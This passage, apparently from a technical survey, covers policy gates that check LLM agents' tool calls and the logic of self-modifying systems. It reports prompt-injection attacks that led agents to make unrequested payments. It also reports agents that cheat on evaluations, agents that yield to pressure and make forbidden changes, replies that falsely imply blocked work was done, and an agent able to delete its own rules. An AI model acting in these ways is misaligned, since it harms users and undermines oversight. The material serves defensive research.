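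For self-driving cars, o1's rules prevented violations in five of eight traffic scenarios, while hand-written rules prevented them in all eight. One of o1's rules applied the speed limit for fog and rain only in the fast lane. Another made the car stop suddenly for any obstacle within five metres, whereas the hand-written version adjusted the following distance. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise requirements, which would have helped with the pouring rule, but the speed limit error seems to have been a misreading.

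### Proofs about generated policies

A program verifier can check generated code against a formal statement of what the code should do. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, have a model write a policy as a Python function, together with a contract for it. The contract consists of preconditions, which must hold before the function runs, and postconditions, which must hold afterwards. Nagini, a verifier for Python, then tries to prove

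{preconditions} policy {postconditions}

A successful proof means that if the function starts in a state that meets the preconditions, it will finish in one that meets the postconditions. If the proof fails, the model receives the error and tries again.

Before this stage, the system lists ambiguities in the user's request and asks the user to resolve them. If no user is available, it picks the most plausible reading. It also generates ordinary software tests and revises the function until it passes them.

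The proof shows that the function matches the contract, but a model wrote both from the same request. If the model took "vehicle" to exclude bicycles, the contract and the function could both contain that mistake, and the proof would still succeed. Miculicich and colleagues therefore say that users must check the contract themselves. The proof also doesn't cover the function's inputs. During operation, another model reads the agent's data and fills in the arguments, so it could pass the wrong recipient to a correct function.

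The experiments don't show what the proof adds, because the attack success rate had fallen to zero before the verifier ran. On a benchmark of attacks against agents, 53.5% succeeded on average without a policy, 10% with the model's first version of the policy, and none after the clarification and testing stages.

A language model that judged compliance directly also stopped every attack. But with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, 40.2% of tasks succeeded under that judge, compared with 63.3% under VeriGuard. The difference may come more from how VeriGuard responds to a violation than from the verified code. Task success was 38.1% when VeriGuard only blocked the offending action, and 63.3% when it also explained the violation and let the agent make a new plan.

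### Cedar policies generated from instructions

Cedar, AWS's policy language, makes some checks easier because its tools can analyse a policy for every possible request. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) uses a model to write Cedar policies from an agent's instructions, its tool descriptions and policy documents. Cedar's tools reject policies that have faulty syntax, contradict each other or can never have any effect. A second model then judges whether the policies match the original text.

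Mondl and colleagues applied this method to an 88-rule policy for an agent that works with medical records. An earlier team had written code for 23 of those rules by hand. The generated policies were tested on recordings of agents doing ordinary medical tasks, and they blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which the agent tried to change a record. Mondl and colleagues take this as evidence that their generated policies cover more of the original policy than the hand-written code does.

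The experiment measured how much the gate blocked but didn't assess whether those blocks were right, so a policy that blocked every change would score even higher. Two of the most active rules required the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before each change. The recorded agents probably had little reason to do either, since nobody had enforced these rules on them. The researchers warn that overly narrow policies lead developers to switch protection off.

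AutoCedar checks the meaning of a policy more directly. A reviewer, either a person or another model, approves the interpretation before a model writes any policy. The system breaks the document into small conditions, such as "the user belongs to the band that made this album", and shows the reviewer each one in plain English next to its source sentence. The reviewer also judges whether each list of permissions is complete.

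From the approved conditions, the system calculates two kinds of limit. A *floor* is a set of requests that the final policy must allow, and a *ceiling* is a set that it must not exceed:

floor ⊆ requests the policy allows ⊆ ceiling

For the album, the floor includes band members' downloads of tracks that aren't under embargo, and the ceiling excludes downloads by fans. A model then writes the policy, and Cedar's analyser either proves that the policy stays within these limits or produces a request that the policy handles wrongly. The model uses that request to correct the policy but can't change the limits.

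Vatsa and colleagues compared the results with independently prepared reference policies. AutoCedar's policy allowed exactly the same requests as the reference in 178 of 200 cases (89%), compared with 132 (66%) when the same model wrote the policy directly. The system returns only policies that the analyser has checked against the limits, so most of the remaining 22 differences probably come from limits that were wrong or that left some requests undecided. If a reviewer approves a limit that misreads the written policy, every later check will test against that mistake.

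### A standing policy or a policy for each request

All these methods start from a document or a general instruction that applies to every user. A gate can instead derive its rules from the user's current request. In the automatic version of Progent, a gate that checks tool names and arguments, a model writes a new policy for each task and updates it as the task proceeds.

Yu and colleagues compared Progent with NOMOS on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The same 26-billion-parameter model was the agent in every condition and also wrote Progent's policies. Each condition had 288 runs with attacks and 48 without.

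| Gate | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Progent, automatic version | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

The 8.3-point difference between the two gates in normal work is not statistically significant, because the benchmark has only 16 banking tasks. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 4.2 points in Progent's favour to 25 points in NOMOS's favour. The difference in tasks completed under attack is significant.

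Progent's 16 failures against attacks all occurred because the user didn't state the recipient's account number, so a policy based on the request alone couldn't identify the right account. Twelve came from two tasks in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill, and four from requests to refund somebody. The NOMOS rule that limits payments to known recipients applies however the user phrases the request, so it excluded the attacker's account in all of these tasks. However, it also refused the genuine payee in the bill-file task described earlier.

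The setup of the comparison favours NOMOS in some respects. NOMOS's developers ran the comparison, and they also wrote the banking policy, because AgentDojo doesn't supply one. They revised that policy once after seeing it obstruct normal tasks, so the 70.8% figure doesn't come from a held-out test. Progent also had to rely on a small model to write its policies. According to Yu and colleagues, Progent's developers reported an attack success rate of 1.0% on AgentDojo with model-written policies, with a drop of about three points on normal tasks.

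The figure of zero for NOMOS also leaves out some harm, because it counts only attacks that achieved the attacker's stated goal. In 8 of the 288 runs, the hidden instructions still led the agent to pay somebody already in the account's history, which the standing rule allows. With Llama 3.3 as the agent, this happened in 11 of 140 runs. In one of them, the agent sent four payments of $10,000, although the user had only asked a question.

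A policy derived from that question could have ruled out payments altogether. The standing policy specifies which recipients are acceptable in general, while the request shows whether the user wants a payment at all. Tether allows policies to be combined, so an operator could require an action to satisfy both policies. This would stop payments like those four as well as most payments to strangers, but it would also block every legitimate action that either policy wrongly refused.

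## What gating did to agents in experiments

A gate could raise or lower the share of tasks an agent completes, because a blocked agent may recover or get stuck. Most experiments on this question use the simulated airline desk of τ²-Bench, where a language model plays the customer. A run succeeds if the agent leaves the database in the correct state and tells the customer any facts the task requires.

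### Success on the airline tasks

The four gates of Reddy and colleagues are short hand-written programs that block ineligible cancellations, wrong baggage charges, changes to the number of passengers, and changes to records that the agent hasn't read. The researchers ran GPT-4o mini five times on each of the 50 airline tasks, both with and without the gates. Success rose from 74 of 250 runs (29.6%) without the gates to 105 (42.0%) with them, a gain of 12.4 points (95% confidence interval 4 to 21). A replication with 15 new runs of each task gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%.

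The agent also became more consistent. It succeeded in all five runs on 8% of the tasks without gates and on 26% with them. Most of the improvement in success rate came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something, where the rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance.

With GPT-5.2 as the agent, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. Reddy and colleagues call this result only suggestive, because they didn't replicate it and its confidence interval begins at 0.4 points. A different gate has since given a similar gain with the same model.

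*Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) first tested its gate, FORGE, on three airline tasks and three shop tasks, chosen to lead agents into different kinds of violation. In one, a customer keeps pressing for a cancellation that the policy forbids. Across Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, agents succeeded in 52 of 90 runs without the gate and 88 of 90 with it. The gated agents didn't have the written policy in their prompt and learned its limits from the gate's refusals.

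When Palumbo and colleagues then ran all 50 airline tasks and all 114 shop tasks, with the policy in every prompt, the gains were much smaller. Average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the shop. The earlier tasks were chosen for their difficulty, which probably explains much of the difference. Reddy and colleagues saw the same effect, with a gain of 30 points on eight tasks with many violations but only 12.4 points on the full set.

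The airline average also hides large differences between models. These figures follow from the results that Palumbo and colleagues give for tasks with and without a block:

| Model | Airline tasks with at least one block | Success without gate | Success with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 19 of 50 | 63.0% | 77.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12 of 50 | 78.5% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 of 50 | 82.5% | 81.0% |

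The gate helped GPT-5.2 most because that model attempted forbidden calls on the most tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro attempted almost no forbidden calls, and its small decline is probably ordinary variation between runs.

### Accurate and inaccurate gates

A set of gates can improve results overall even if one of them does harm, so Reddy and colleagues checked every blocked call against the benchmark's reference solution. They counted a block as correct if the solution didn't contain that call. They also audited a fifth gate, for basic-economy bookings, which the main experiment didn't use.

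| Gate | Blocks | Correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| cancellation eligibility | 161 | 161 | 100% |
| read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 | 78% |
| baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| basic economy | 18 | 15 | 83% |
| passenger count | 9 | 9 | 100% |

The baggage gate blocked 40 calls the agent needed to make. It always returns the same result for the same call and facts, but that result was usually wrong. When the researchers removed each of the five gates in turn, only removing the cancellation gate lowered success.

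The reference solution is an imperfect standard because it can omit calls that are permitted. It may also be too strict a standard for the second gate. If the gate blocks an agent that tries to make the right change without first looking up the record, the audit counts the block as an error, even though the gate applied its rule correctly.

The cancellation gate helped most on a task in which the customer lies about when they made the booking. Agents using GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 handled this task correctly in all 16 runs with the gate and in at most 1 of 16 without it. More forceful instructions would probably not have helped, because the agent had the rule but got the facts wrong. On another task, GPT-4o mini repeatedly got the same refusal and failed all five runs. GPT-5.2 also did worse on three tasks after the gates blocked an action.

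Such gates added little in two control experiments. In the first, the shop's tools already rejected many forbidden calls with an error, so the gates mostly repeated their checks. On eight shop tasks, agents succeeded in 40 of 64 runs without gates and 37 of 64 with them. The difference is within chance, and a mistake in one gate accounts for much of it. The second experiment used the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models call software functions correctly. The gate blocked nothing in 200 tasks, and the success rate was 52.5% without it and 51.0% with it.

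Reddy and colleagues wrote their gates for the same 50 tasks they tested them on, and the replication used new runs of those tasks. It is therefore uncertain how well the gates would work on unfamiliar requests, although the cancellation gate's record suggests that this gate, at least, isn't fitted to particular tasks.

### Fewer violations and fewer actions

Success rates don't count violations directly. Yu and colleagues counted violations for NOMOS by applying a separate, hand-written set of rules to every call that changed the database. The last column is the difference between the two before it.

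| Test | Gate | Changes made | Violations | Compliant changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, Gemma 4 | no | 353 | 234 (66.3%) | 119 |
| Airline, Gemma 4 | yes | 116 | 3 (2.6%) | 113 |
| Shop, Gemma 4 | no | 611 | 188 (30.8%) | 423 |
| Shop, Gemma 4 | yes | 582 | 40 (6.9%) | 542 |
| Airline, Llama 3.3 | no | 413 | 359 (86.9%) | 54 |
| Airline, Llama 3.3 | yes | 28 | 2 (7.1%) | 26 |

The violation rate fell sharply in all three tests, but the airline agents also made far fewer changes. An agent can have a low violation rate because it follows the rules or because it does very little. For Gemma 4, the number of compliant changes stayed almost the same, at 119 and 113, which suggests that nearly all the changes the gate removed were violations.

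That conclusion depends on how one reads the confirmation rule. In the table, a change counts as compliant only if the customer gave a separate "yes" for it. On the laxer reading, in which one "yes" covers every change the agent has announced, about 223 of the ungated airline changes were compliant, and the gated agent made only half as many. The choice of reading matters a good deal because the confirmation rule caused 61% of the airline blocks.

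Gemma 4's success rate on the airline tasks nevertheless rose from 39.2% to 47.6%. This gain could be due to chance, but the gains in its rates of succeeding in all of two, three or four runs are statistically significant. Llama 3.3's success rate doubled, from 22.8% to 46.8%, although the model made only 28 changes in 250 runs with the gate.

An agent can succeed while doing so little because many of the tasks call for a refusal. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) reports that in 24 of 50 airline tasks, the correct outcome is to change nothing. An agent that never changed the database could therefore pass up to 48% of the tasks, provided it also told customers what they needed to know. If the version that Yu and colleagues used has a similar mix, the gated Llama agent may have succeeded mainly by turning customers down. Refusing is right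 when a request is forbidden, but it doesn't help a customer who is entitled to a change.

The shop results are better evidence that a gate can reduce violations without making the agent do less. The gated agent made nearly as many changes as the ungated one, and more of them were compliant. The success rate fell from 52.4% to 50.2% with the gate, a difference that could be due to chance. Almost all of the 40 remaining violations involve clauses that the compiled rules omit or only partly cover.

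With an LLM judge in place of the gate, the agent had almost the same success rate on the airline tasks, 47.2%. When the judge was a small local model, however, the agent succeeded in all five runs on only 16% of the tasks, compared with 32% under the gate.

### Showing, telling and enforcing

When a gate blocks a call, it usually also tells the agent what was wrong. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that part of their gain may come from this message. The VeriGuard tests in the previous section suggest the same.

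Zhang and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the two. A simulated user gives the agent a purchasing project of ten steps, some of which must come before others. Over 44 turns, the user requests steps out of order, cancels one and changes some of the dependencies. The user also sets traps by requesting steps too early or mentioning finished steps without ordering a repeat. The agent carries out a step by writing its code and a work-order number, so a program can score the result exactly. A run succeeds only if the agent does each eligible requested step once, repeats a step whenever the user explicitly orders it, and does nothing else.

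The agent worked under four conditions:

- With the bare transcript, it had only the conversation to go on.
- When shown the state, it also saw an accurate checklist of every step on each turn.
- When told, it received a line about the current request, such as that the step was already done.
- Under enforcement, it received the same line, and a gate refused any step that was finished, cancelled or not yet allowed.

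Each figure below is the share of 128 runs that succeeded.

| Condition | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B with reasoning | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| bare transcript | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| shown | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| told | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| enforced | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The agents did worse with the checklist, even though it was always correct and the other two aids used a record that the model had compiled from the user's instructions. In one run, the agent wrote that the checklist already marked the step as done and then ordered it again.

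The 0.98 mostly measures the accuracy of the gate's record and doesn't show that the gate made the agent competent. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a program with no memory that tried to carry out every request would score 0.99 behind the same gate. The gap between telling and enforcing also depends on how the runs are scored. The main method counts an order code as a new order even if the agent quotes it while declining to act. When the researchers stopped counting such quotations, the gap was no longer statistically significant for Qwen3-235B.

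A stronger model needed less help. DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning succeeded in 16 of 32 runs with the bare transcript, and in all 32 when a sentence was added stating that each step is to be performed once. The same sentence raised the number of successes for the version without reasoning only from 4 to 11.

An agent's reply can also mislead the user after the gate refuses an action. The gate originally reported a refusal on the next turn, and in 70 of 86 cases the smaller Qwen model's reply read as if the model had done the work. When the gate reported the refusal within the same turn, none of 89 replies read that way.

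### Why one airline agent gained and another did not

Zhang and colleagues then applied the same conditions to the airline tasks, using 16 rules that a model had compiled from the policy. Here, the agent in the "shown" condition saw the relevant facts and rules whenever it read or changed a record. In the "told" condition, it received a warning before a forbidden call but could override it by repeating the call. Qwen3-235B attempted each task twice.

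| Condition | Success | Forbidden changes made |
|---|---|---|
| no aid | 0.39 | 26 |
| shown | 0.52 | 4 |
| told | 0.49 | 8 |
| enforced | 0.54 | 0 |

All three aids raised success, and the differences between them could be due to chance. Much of the gain in completed tasks may therefore come from giving the agent the right information at the right time. Only the gate prevented every forbidden change (last column). With warnings alone, the agent sometimes gave in to the customer. In one run, the customer claimed that a colleague had promised a cancellation, and the agent made it as a "goodwill gesture".

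The gate made no clear difference to Qwen3.6-35B's success rate, which was 0.730 without it and 0.755 with it. This model attempted something the rules forbid in only 7 of 200 runs, compared with 24 of 100 for Qwen3-235B. Its mistakes were mostly wrong flights, payment methods or passenger details in calls that the policy allows, and eligibility rules can't detect those.

The model that gained nothing from gating is the smaller of the two, so size doesn't predict which models need a gate. An even smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, attempted forbidden changes in 3% of runs, compared with 24% for GPT-4.1 mini.

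### When the gate has to recognise the right moment

The airline's rules depend on recorded facts such as the cabin class. PM-Bench tests whether an agent remembers to act at the right time, which is harder to record. It takes the agent through a simulated week of 80 steps, in which 81 tasks fall due. Some are due when a cue appears in a short scene, some at a certain time, and some when the agent learns a fact it has to look up. At each step, the agent chooses which tasks to do.

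Zhang and colleagues kept a record of each task and its trigger, and tested two gates. The first used a language model to decide which tasks were due and blocked all others. The second blocked only tasks that the record listed as finished or cancelled. The figures are average F1 scores over four runs.

| Condition | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|
| bare transcript | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| shown | 0.77 | 0.72 |
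| told | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| enforced, gate judges what is due | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| enforced, gate checks only the record | 0.72 | 0.66 |

Enforcing the model's judgement reduced Qwen3.6-35B's performance because that judgement identified only 37% of the tasks that were due. The gate blocked about 22 choices per run, about 17 of which were correct. The larger model avoided this loss mainly because it seldom chose a task that the gate's software hadn't already announced. As a result, it also followed the wrong announcements.

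The record itself was more useful. It reminded the agent which condition each task was waiting for, and Qwen3-235B's false alarms fell from about eight per run to one. All the runs used the same simulated week, so the exact scores may differ on other schedules.

A similar weakness appeared in the purchasing project when the researchers varied the wording of requests. The software behind the gate has to match each request to a step, which was easy while the requests followed fixed templates. After another model reworded them, the software still matched almost 98% correctly, making about one mistake in 44 turns. Success fell from 1.00 to 0.78 under enforcement and from 0.92 to 0.58 with telling. The agents with only the transcript or the checklist did about as well as before.

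### The cost to ordinary tasks

The airline tasks favour gates, because a violation there usually leaves the database wrong and so fails the task anyway. AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, by contrast, contain no attack for the gate to stop, so they show what protection costs. Yu and colleagues ran Gemma 4 on the benchmark's three other suites besides banking:

| Suite | Successful attacks, without → with gate | Ordinary tasks completed, without → with gate |
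|---|---|---|
| Slack | 70.5% → 0.0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |
| Workspace | 7.3% → 0.0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |

Gating blocks the most useful work when the agent has to find its targets by reading messages, as in many Slack tasks, because the rules reject targets that the user didn't name. In the Slack suite, the gate stopped every attack by making the agent nearly useless. In the workspace suite, only 7.3% of attacks succeeded without a gate, so an operator might reasonably decide that the protection isn't worth the lost work.

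With more precise rules, a gated agent completes more ordinary tasks, though still fewer than it would without a gate. Palumbo and colleagues compared two policies on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, in each case repeating the user's request after every batch of tool results. Without a gate, the agent completed 83.7% of ordinary tasks, and 14.1% of attacks succeeded. Under a policy that treats everything the agent does after reading untrusted text as untrusted, it completed 33.2% of tasks, and 0.6% of attacks succeeded. Under a policy that checks where each argument came from, it completed 62.5% of tasks, and 0.9% of attacks succeeded.

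A gate hinders an agent much less when the agent can easily meet its conditions. Palumbo and colleagues also tested a group of agents that researches drug safety and needs a supervisor's approval before it queries a US government database. The agents made 40 unapproved queries in 15 runs without a gate and none with one. They answered all 15 questions correctly in both conditions. The gate added some time and computing cost because the agents had to request approval after each refusal and try again.

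### How evaluators count violations

Benchmarks that check only the final database miss many violations, and a result of zero violations covers only the rules that somebody encoded. Palumbo and colleagues checked 1,368 ungated shop runs against two rules that the scorer doesn't test. In 17 runs, the agent had looked up products before authenticating the customer, and 13 of those runs received full marks. Both written policies also limit the agent to one tool call at a time. Agents broke this rule in about a third of the airline turns in which they used tools, with or without the gate, because neither the scorer nor the gate checked it.

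Yu and colleagues also counted *safe completions*, which are successful runs that didn't violate the encoded rules. In the shop, gating raised the share of safe completions from 41.0% to 47.8%. Ordinary success fell slightly, but 52 of the 239 successful ungated runs had contained a violation and so didn't count as safe. If one "yes" is taken to approve several changes, the ungated figure is 47.1% and the gain almost disappears. For the airline, safe completions rose by at least 12 points on either reading.

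Two evaluators can also disagree widely. In the earlier test with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the hand-written rules and the model agreed no more often than chance. Yu and colleagues also had the model review 109 calls that the gate would have refused in otherwise successful runs. It classified 57 as permitted, and 48 of those depended on whether the customer had to confirm each change separately. A more accurate evaluator wouldn't settle this disagreement, because it is about what the policy requires, and the operator has to decide that.

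Evaluators also differ on whether a blocked attempt counts as a successful attack. One AgentDojo attack on Slack asks the agent to invite a stranger, add them to a channel and then remove them. The benchmark scores this attack by the calls the agent issued, even if none of them ran. With Llama 3.3, the reported success rate of attacks on the gated Slack agent was 10.5%, although the gate had blocked every malicious call. Palumbo and colleagues found the same problem. When they counted only attacks that took effect, the success rate under their more precise policy fell from 0.9% to 0.2%.

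### How much the need differs by model

The strongest models in these gate experiments were Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, all older than GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Many of the other results come from much weaker models. If newer models attempt fewer violations, the same gates should improve their success less.

Tests of cheating give some indirect evidence of how gating affects agents. In December 2026, the AI safety startup Gray Swan published its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which measures how often agents exploit a loophole to score well without doing the task. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports the results. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives figures from CheatBench, a similar test by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety.

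| Model | Gray Swan | CheatBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 11% |
| Grok | 50.9% (version 4.7) | 78% |
| Gemini | 62.8% (version 3.8 Flash) | 75% |

In both CheatBench and Gray Swan's test, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated far less than Grok or Gemini, though the two tests may have used different versions of Grok and Gemini. The cheating rates differ between the tests, and OpenAI's ranking may too. CheatBench's second most honest model, Muse Spark 1.3, cheated 39% of the time, so any OpenAI model in that test must have cheated at least as often. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places in Gray Swan's test. The choice of scenarios clearly affects the result. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a third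 evaluator, the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations.

Even the lowest rate leaves some need for protection. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan as saying that agents meet such opportunities many times a day and that the rate should be very close to zero. If the opportunities are independent, a rate of 0.8% per opportunity gives about a 55% chance of at least one cheat in 100.

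An operator still can't tell from a cheating rate how much a particular gate would help. A gate can stop an agent from opening a hidden answer file if a rule protects that file, but it can't stop the agent from handing in poor work. A model can also do well on one hazard and badly on another. In Gray Swan's tests of planted instructions, attackers' success rates ranged from 2.3% against Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

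Zhang and colleagues used a more direct measure. They recorded an agent without a gate, applied the rules to the recordings, and calculated the share of runs in which a rule would have blocked something. They had decided beforehand to test the gate on Qwen3.5-9B only if that share reached 15%. It was 3%, so they left the gate out. However, the measure reflects only the customers in the recordings, so an operator who expects attacks would need to include some in the recordings.

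## Changing the rules and the system they govern

Replacing an agent's language model with a newer one changes the proposer but not the gate. A sound gate stays sound after the swap because it blocks every violation, whatever the new model proposes. Changing the rules, the predicates or the gate's code is more serious because it affects every later verdict. If the airline's agent could edit the rule file, it could delete rule AIR-AUTO-FBD-03 with one call that looked like a small edit to a text file, and the gate would then allow every later basic-economy change.

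The simplest protection is to prevent the agent from changing the gate or its rules, as Anderson required for tamper-proofing, but then the agent can't improve them either. Researchers who want self-improving machines have therefore asked what a gate would have to check before letting a system rewrite its own code, perhaps including the gate.

### A machine that rewrites itself after a proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the strictest approach. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. One part of the program, the problem solver, interacts with the outside world, for example by steering a robot. A proof searcher runs alongside it and looks for useful rewrites of the whole program, including the searcher itself.

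The searcher reasons from axioms, which are statements it accepts without proof. The designer writes them into the initial program, and they describe:

- how each instruction changes the machine's memory
- the machine's own initial code
- how the environment responds to the machine's outputs, as far as anyone knows, perhaps in probabilities
- which inputs count as rewards and what each operation costs
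- the utility function, a formula for what the machine should maximize
- ordinary arithmetic and probability theory

A typical utility function is the expected total reward from the present until the end of the machine's life at time T:

u = E[r(now) + … + r(T)]

The machine thus holds its objective in the same formal language as its facts and its world model, and a proof can refer to all of them. A rewrite happens in these steps:

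1. The searcher runs many small programs that write proofs. It favours short programs and doubles everyone's time in each round. A program with a weight of 1/8 gets one step in round 3, two in round 4 and 128 in round 10.
2. Such a program may also write a candidate rewrite, called *switchprog*.
3. The program can extend its proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference or recording what part of the memory contains. It has no instruction for inserting an unsupported claim.
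4. A checking routine compares the last line of the proof with the *target theorem*, which names a moment t slightly in the future.
5. If the line matches and t has not yet passed, the machine hands control to *switchprog* at that moment.

The target theorem is:

u(run *switchprog* at t) > u(keep the present program at t)

*Switchprog* may then overwrite the problem solver, the searcher and the axioms. It may also replace the utility function, but only if the replacement scores higher under the old one. The machine is therefore a gate with a single rule, which covers changes to the rule itself.

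### The global optimality theorem

The right-hand side of the target theorem includes everything the present program would do later, including searching for better rewrites. Suppose the searcher finds a rewrite worth 5 units of reward, but waiting an hour would lead to an incompatible one worth 50. Keeping the present program then has the higher utility, so the target theorem is false for the first rewrite. Schmidhuber proves this in general. If the axioms are consistent, then for any utility function they can express, starting an accepted rewrite has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce another.

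The machine doesn't have to calculate either utility exactly, because it only needs to prove which is greater. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, it is 8 p.m., the agent's fridge is empty and the shops close at 8:30. The agent has no time to work out the best route, but it can prove that leaving now is at least as good as staying hungry. It can then rewrite its plan for the evening and work out the details of the route later. This example uses a relaxed target theorem, with ≥ in place of >.

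"Optimal" here is relative to the axioms and the initial search method. The conclusion requires the axioms to be consistent, because the searcher could prove any rewrite useful from contradictory axioms. It also requires them to be true, because consistent axioms can still prove something false about the world.

### Missing proofs and false axioms

A gate that demands proof can make the same two kinds of error as other gates. It produces a false block when a rewrite would help but has no proof. Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system of the kind such a gate uses leaves some true statements about arithmetic unprovable, and Schmidhuber accepts that his machine must ignore improvements it cannot prove. A real machine must also ignore improvements whose proofs take too long to find. Schmidhuber replies that if no proof exists, humans cannot do much either. That seems wrong about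 engineering, where people routinely adopt improvements based on tests.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that, without restrictive assumptions, nobody can prove that a change to a coding agent will help, even one as seemingly useful as adding a tool for running tests. The tool's effect depends on the task and on how developers trained the agent's language model, so a tool that suits one setup may confuse an agent in another.

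A false axiom can lead the machine to approve a harmful action. Suppose an axiom says that the machine's memory never fails. The machine may correctly derive that deleting its backups saves time and has no downside, and the first memory error then destroys the machine. Schmidhuber allows for uncertainty by letting the axioms describe a set of possible environments with probabilities. The proofs' conclusions can still be false if the real environment is outside that set, just as a shield gives no protection against a danger missing from its world model.

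The utility function can be wrong too. One of Schmidhuber's sample axioms adds 3 to the total reward whenever two particular bits of input are both 1. A machine that found a way to set those bits could prove that doing so was an improvement, whatever its designers had wanted the bits to represent. In a related case he mentions, repeating one simple action forever earns the greatest reward, so the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. He calls such environments uninteresting, but designers could create one by accident. The deletion would still satisfy the target theorem, so the proof would not reveal their mistake.

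### The Löbian obstacle

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) identified a problem that remains even if every axiom is true and proofs take no time to find. The problem concerns an agent that carries out an action b only if a theory T proves S(b), meaning that b is safe. Building a successor that follows the same rule but thinks faster is itself an action, so the agent first needs a proof in T that whatever the successor does will be safe.

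The agent can't check the successor's actions one by one, because a successor worth building will think of actions that its builder has not. The proof has to rest on the successor's general rule. Write □S(b) for "T proves S(b)":

- The agent knows from the successor's code: if the successor does b, then □S(b).
- The agent needs: if the successor does b, then S(b).
- The missing link is: □S(b) → S(b).

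The link says that T's proofs about safety can be trusted. It looks harmless, since the agent already relies on T for its own actions. But Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, applies to any statement φ:

if T proves (□φ → φ), then T proves φ

The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and add "not φ" to T as a new axiom. The enlarged theory proves that T does not prove φ. This is equivalent to the enlarged theory being consistent, so the enlarged theory proves its own consistency. It must therefore be inconsistent, so T already proves φ.

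T can prove that an action is safe if T proves it safe, but only for actions that it can already prove safe. If T could prove the same kind of implication for every statement, it would prove every statement, including false ones. A consistent agent therefore cannot approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does, unless it can settle the successor's decisions in advance.

The obstacle probably affects Gödel machines. Schmidhuber suggests that a machine could easily prove the value of doubling the speed of one of its searcher's subroutines. But a faster searcher helps mainly by finding later rewrites sooner, which is useful only if those rewrites are real improvements. The machine would accept them because it can prove from its axioms that they are useful, but it cannot prove in general that what follows from its axioms is true.

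### Ways around the obstacle

One solution gives each successor a weaker theory, which can prove less than its predecessor's. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom that everything T₀ proves is true, and build T₂ and T₃ in the same way. An agent that uses T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂, which can approve one that uses T₁. The chain ends at T₀, so self-improvement cannot continue indefinitely.

Researchers have also looked for an endless chain of theories in which each proves the next one sound. Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* (2013) shows how such a chain can fail. An agent must ensure that a button is pressed on some day, but each day it can prove that its successor will ensure this, so it does nothing. Every successor does the same, and nobody ever presses the button. Pressing the button eventually is a liveness property, so no single day of inaction violates it.

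A third approach keeps the theory and the proof checker outside the part that agents can rewrite. The builder then has to prove only that the successor's actions will go through the same checker, not that the checker is right. The gates for language-model agents described earlier work this way. The agents can't improve the checker's logic, and confidence in the checker has to come from its human designers.

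Agents can also reason with probabilities instead of proofs. Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning, as Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses this to sketch conditions under which an agent that maximizes expected utility has no incentive to modify itself. In the simplest case, the agent makes one calculation to choose a complete policy, which specifies what to do in every situation. If utility depends only on outward behaviour, any policy that includes self-modification has an equivalent that behaves identically without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

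Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying, because an agent that settles everything at once never has to trust a later version of itself. An agent that decides one step at a time has to trust its later self, and the two can fail to coordinate. In their example, an agent chooses a red or a green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It wins $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it believes its other choice is red with probability q, it expects to win 5q dollars from red and 10(1 − q) dollars from green, so it picks red whenever q is above two thirds.

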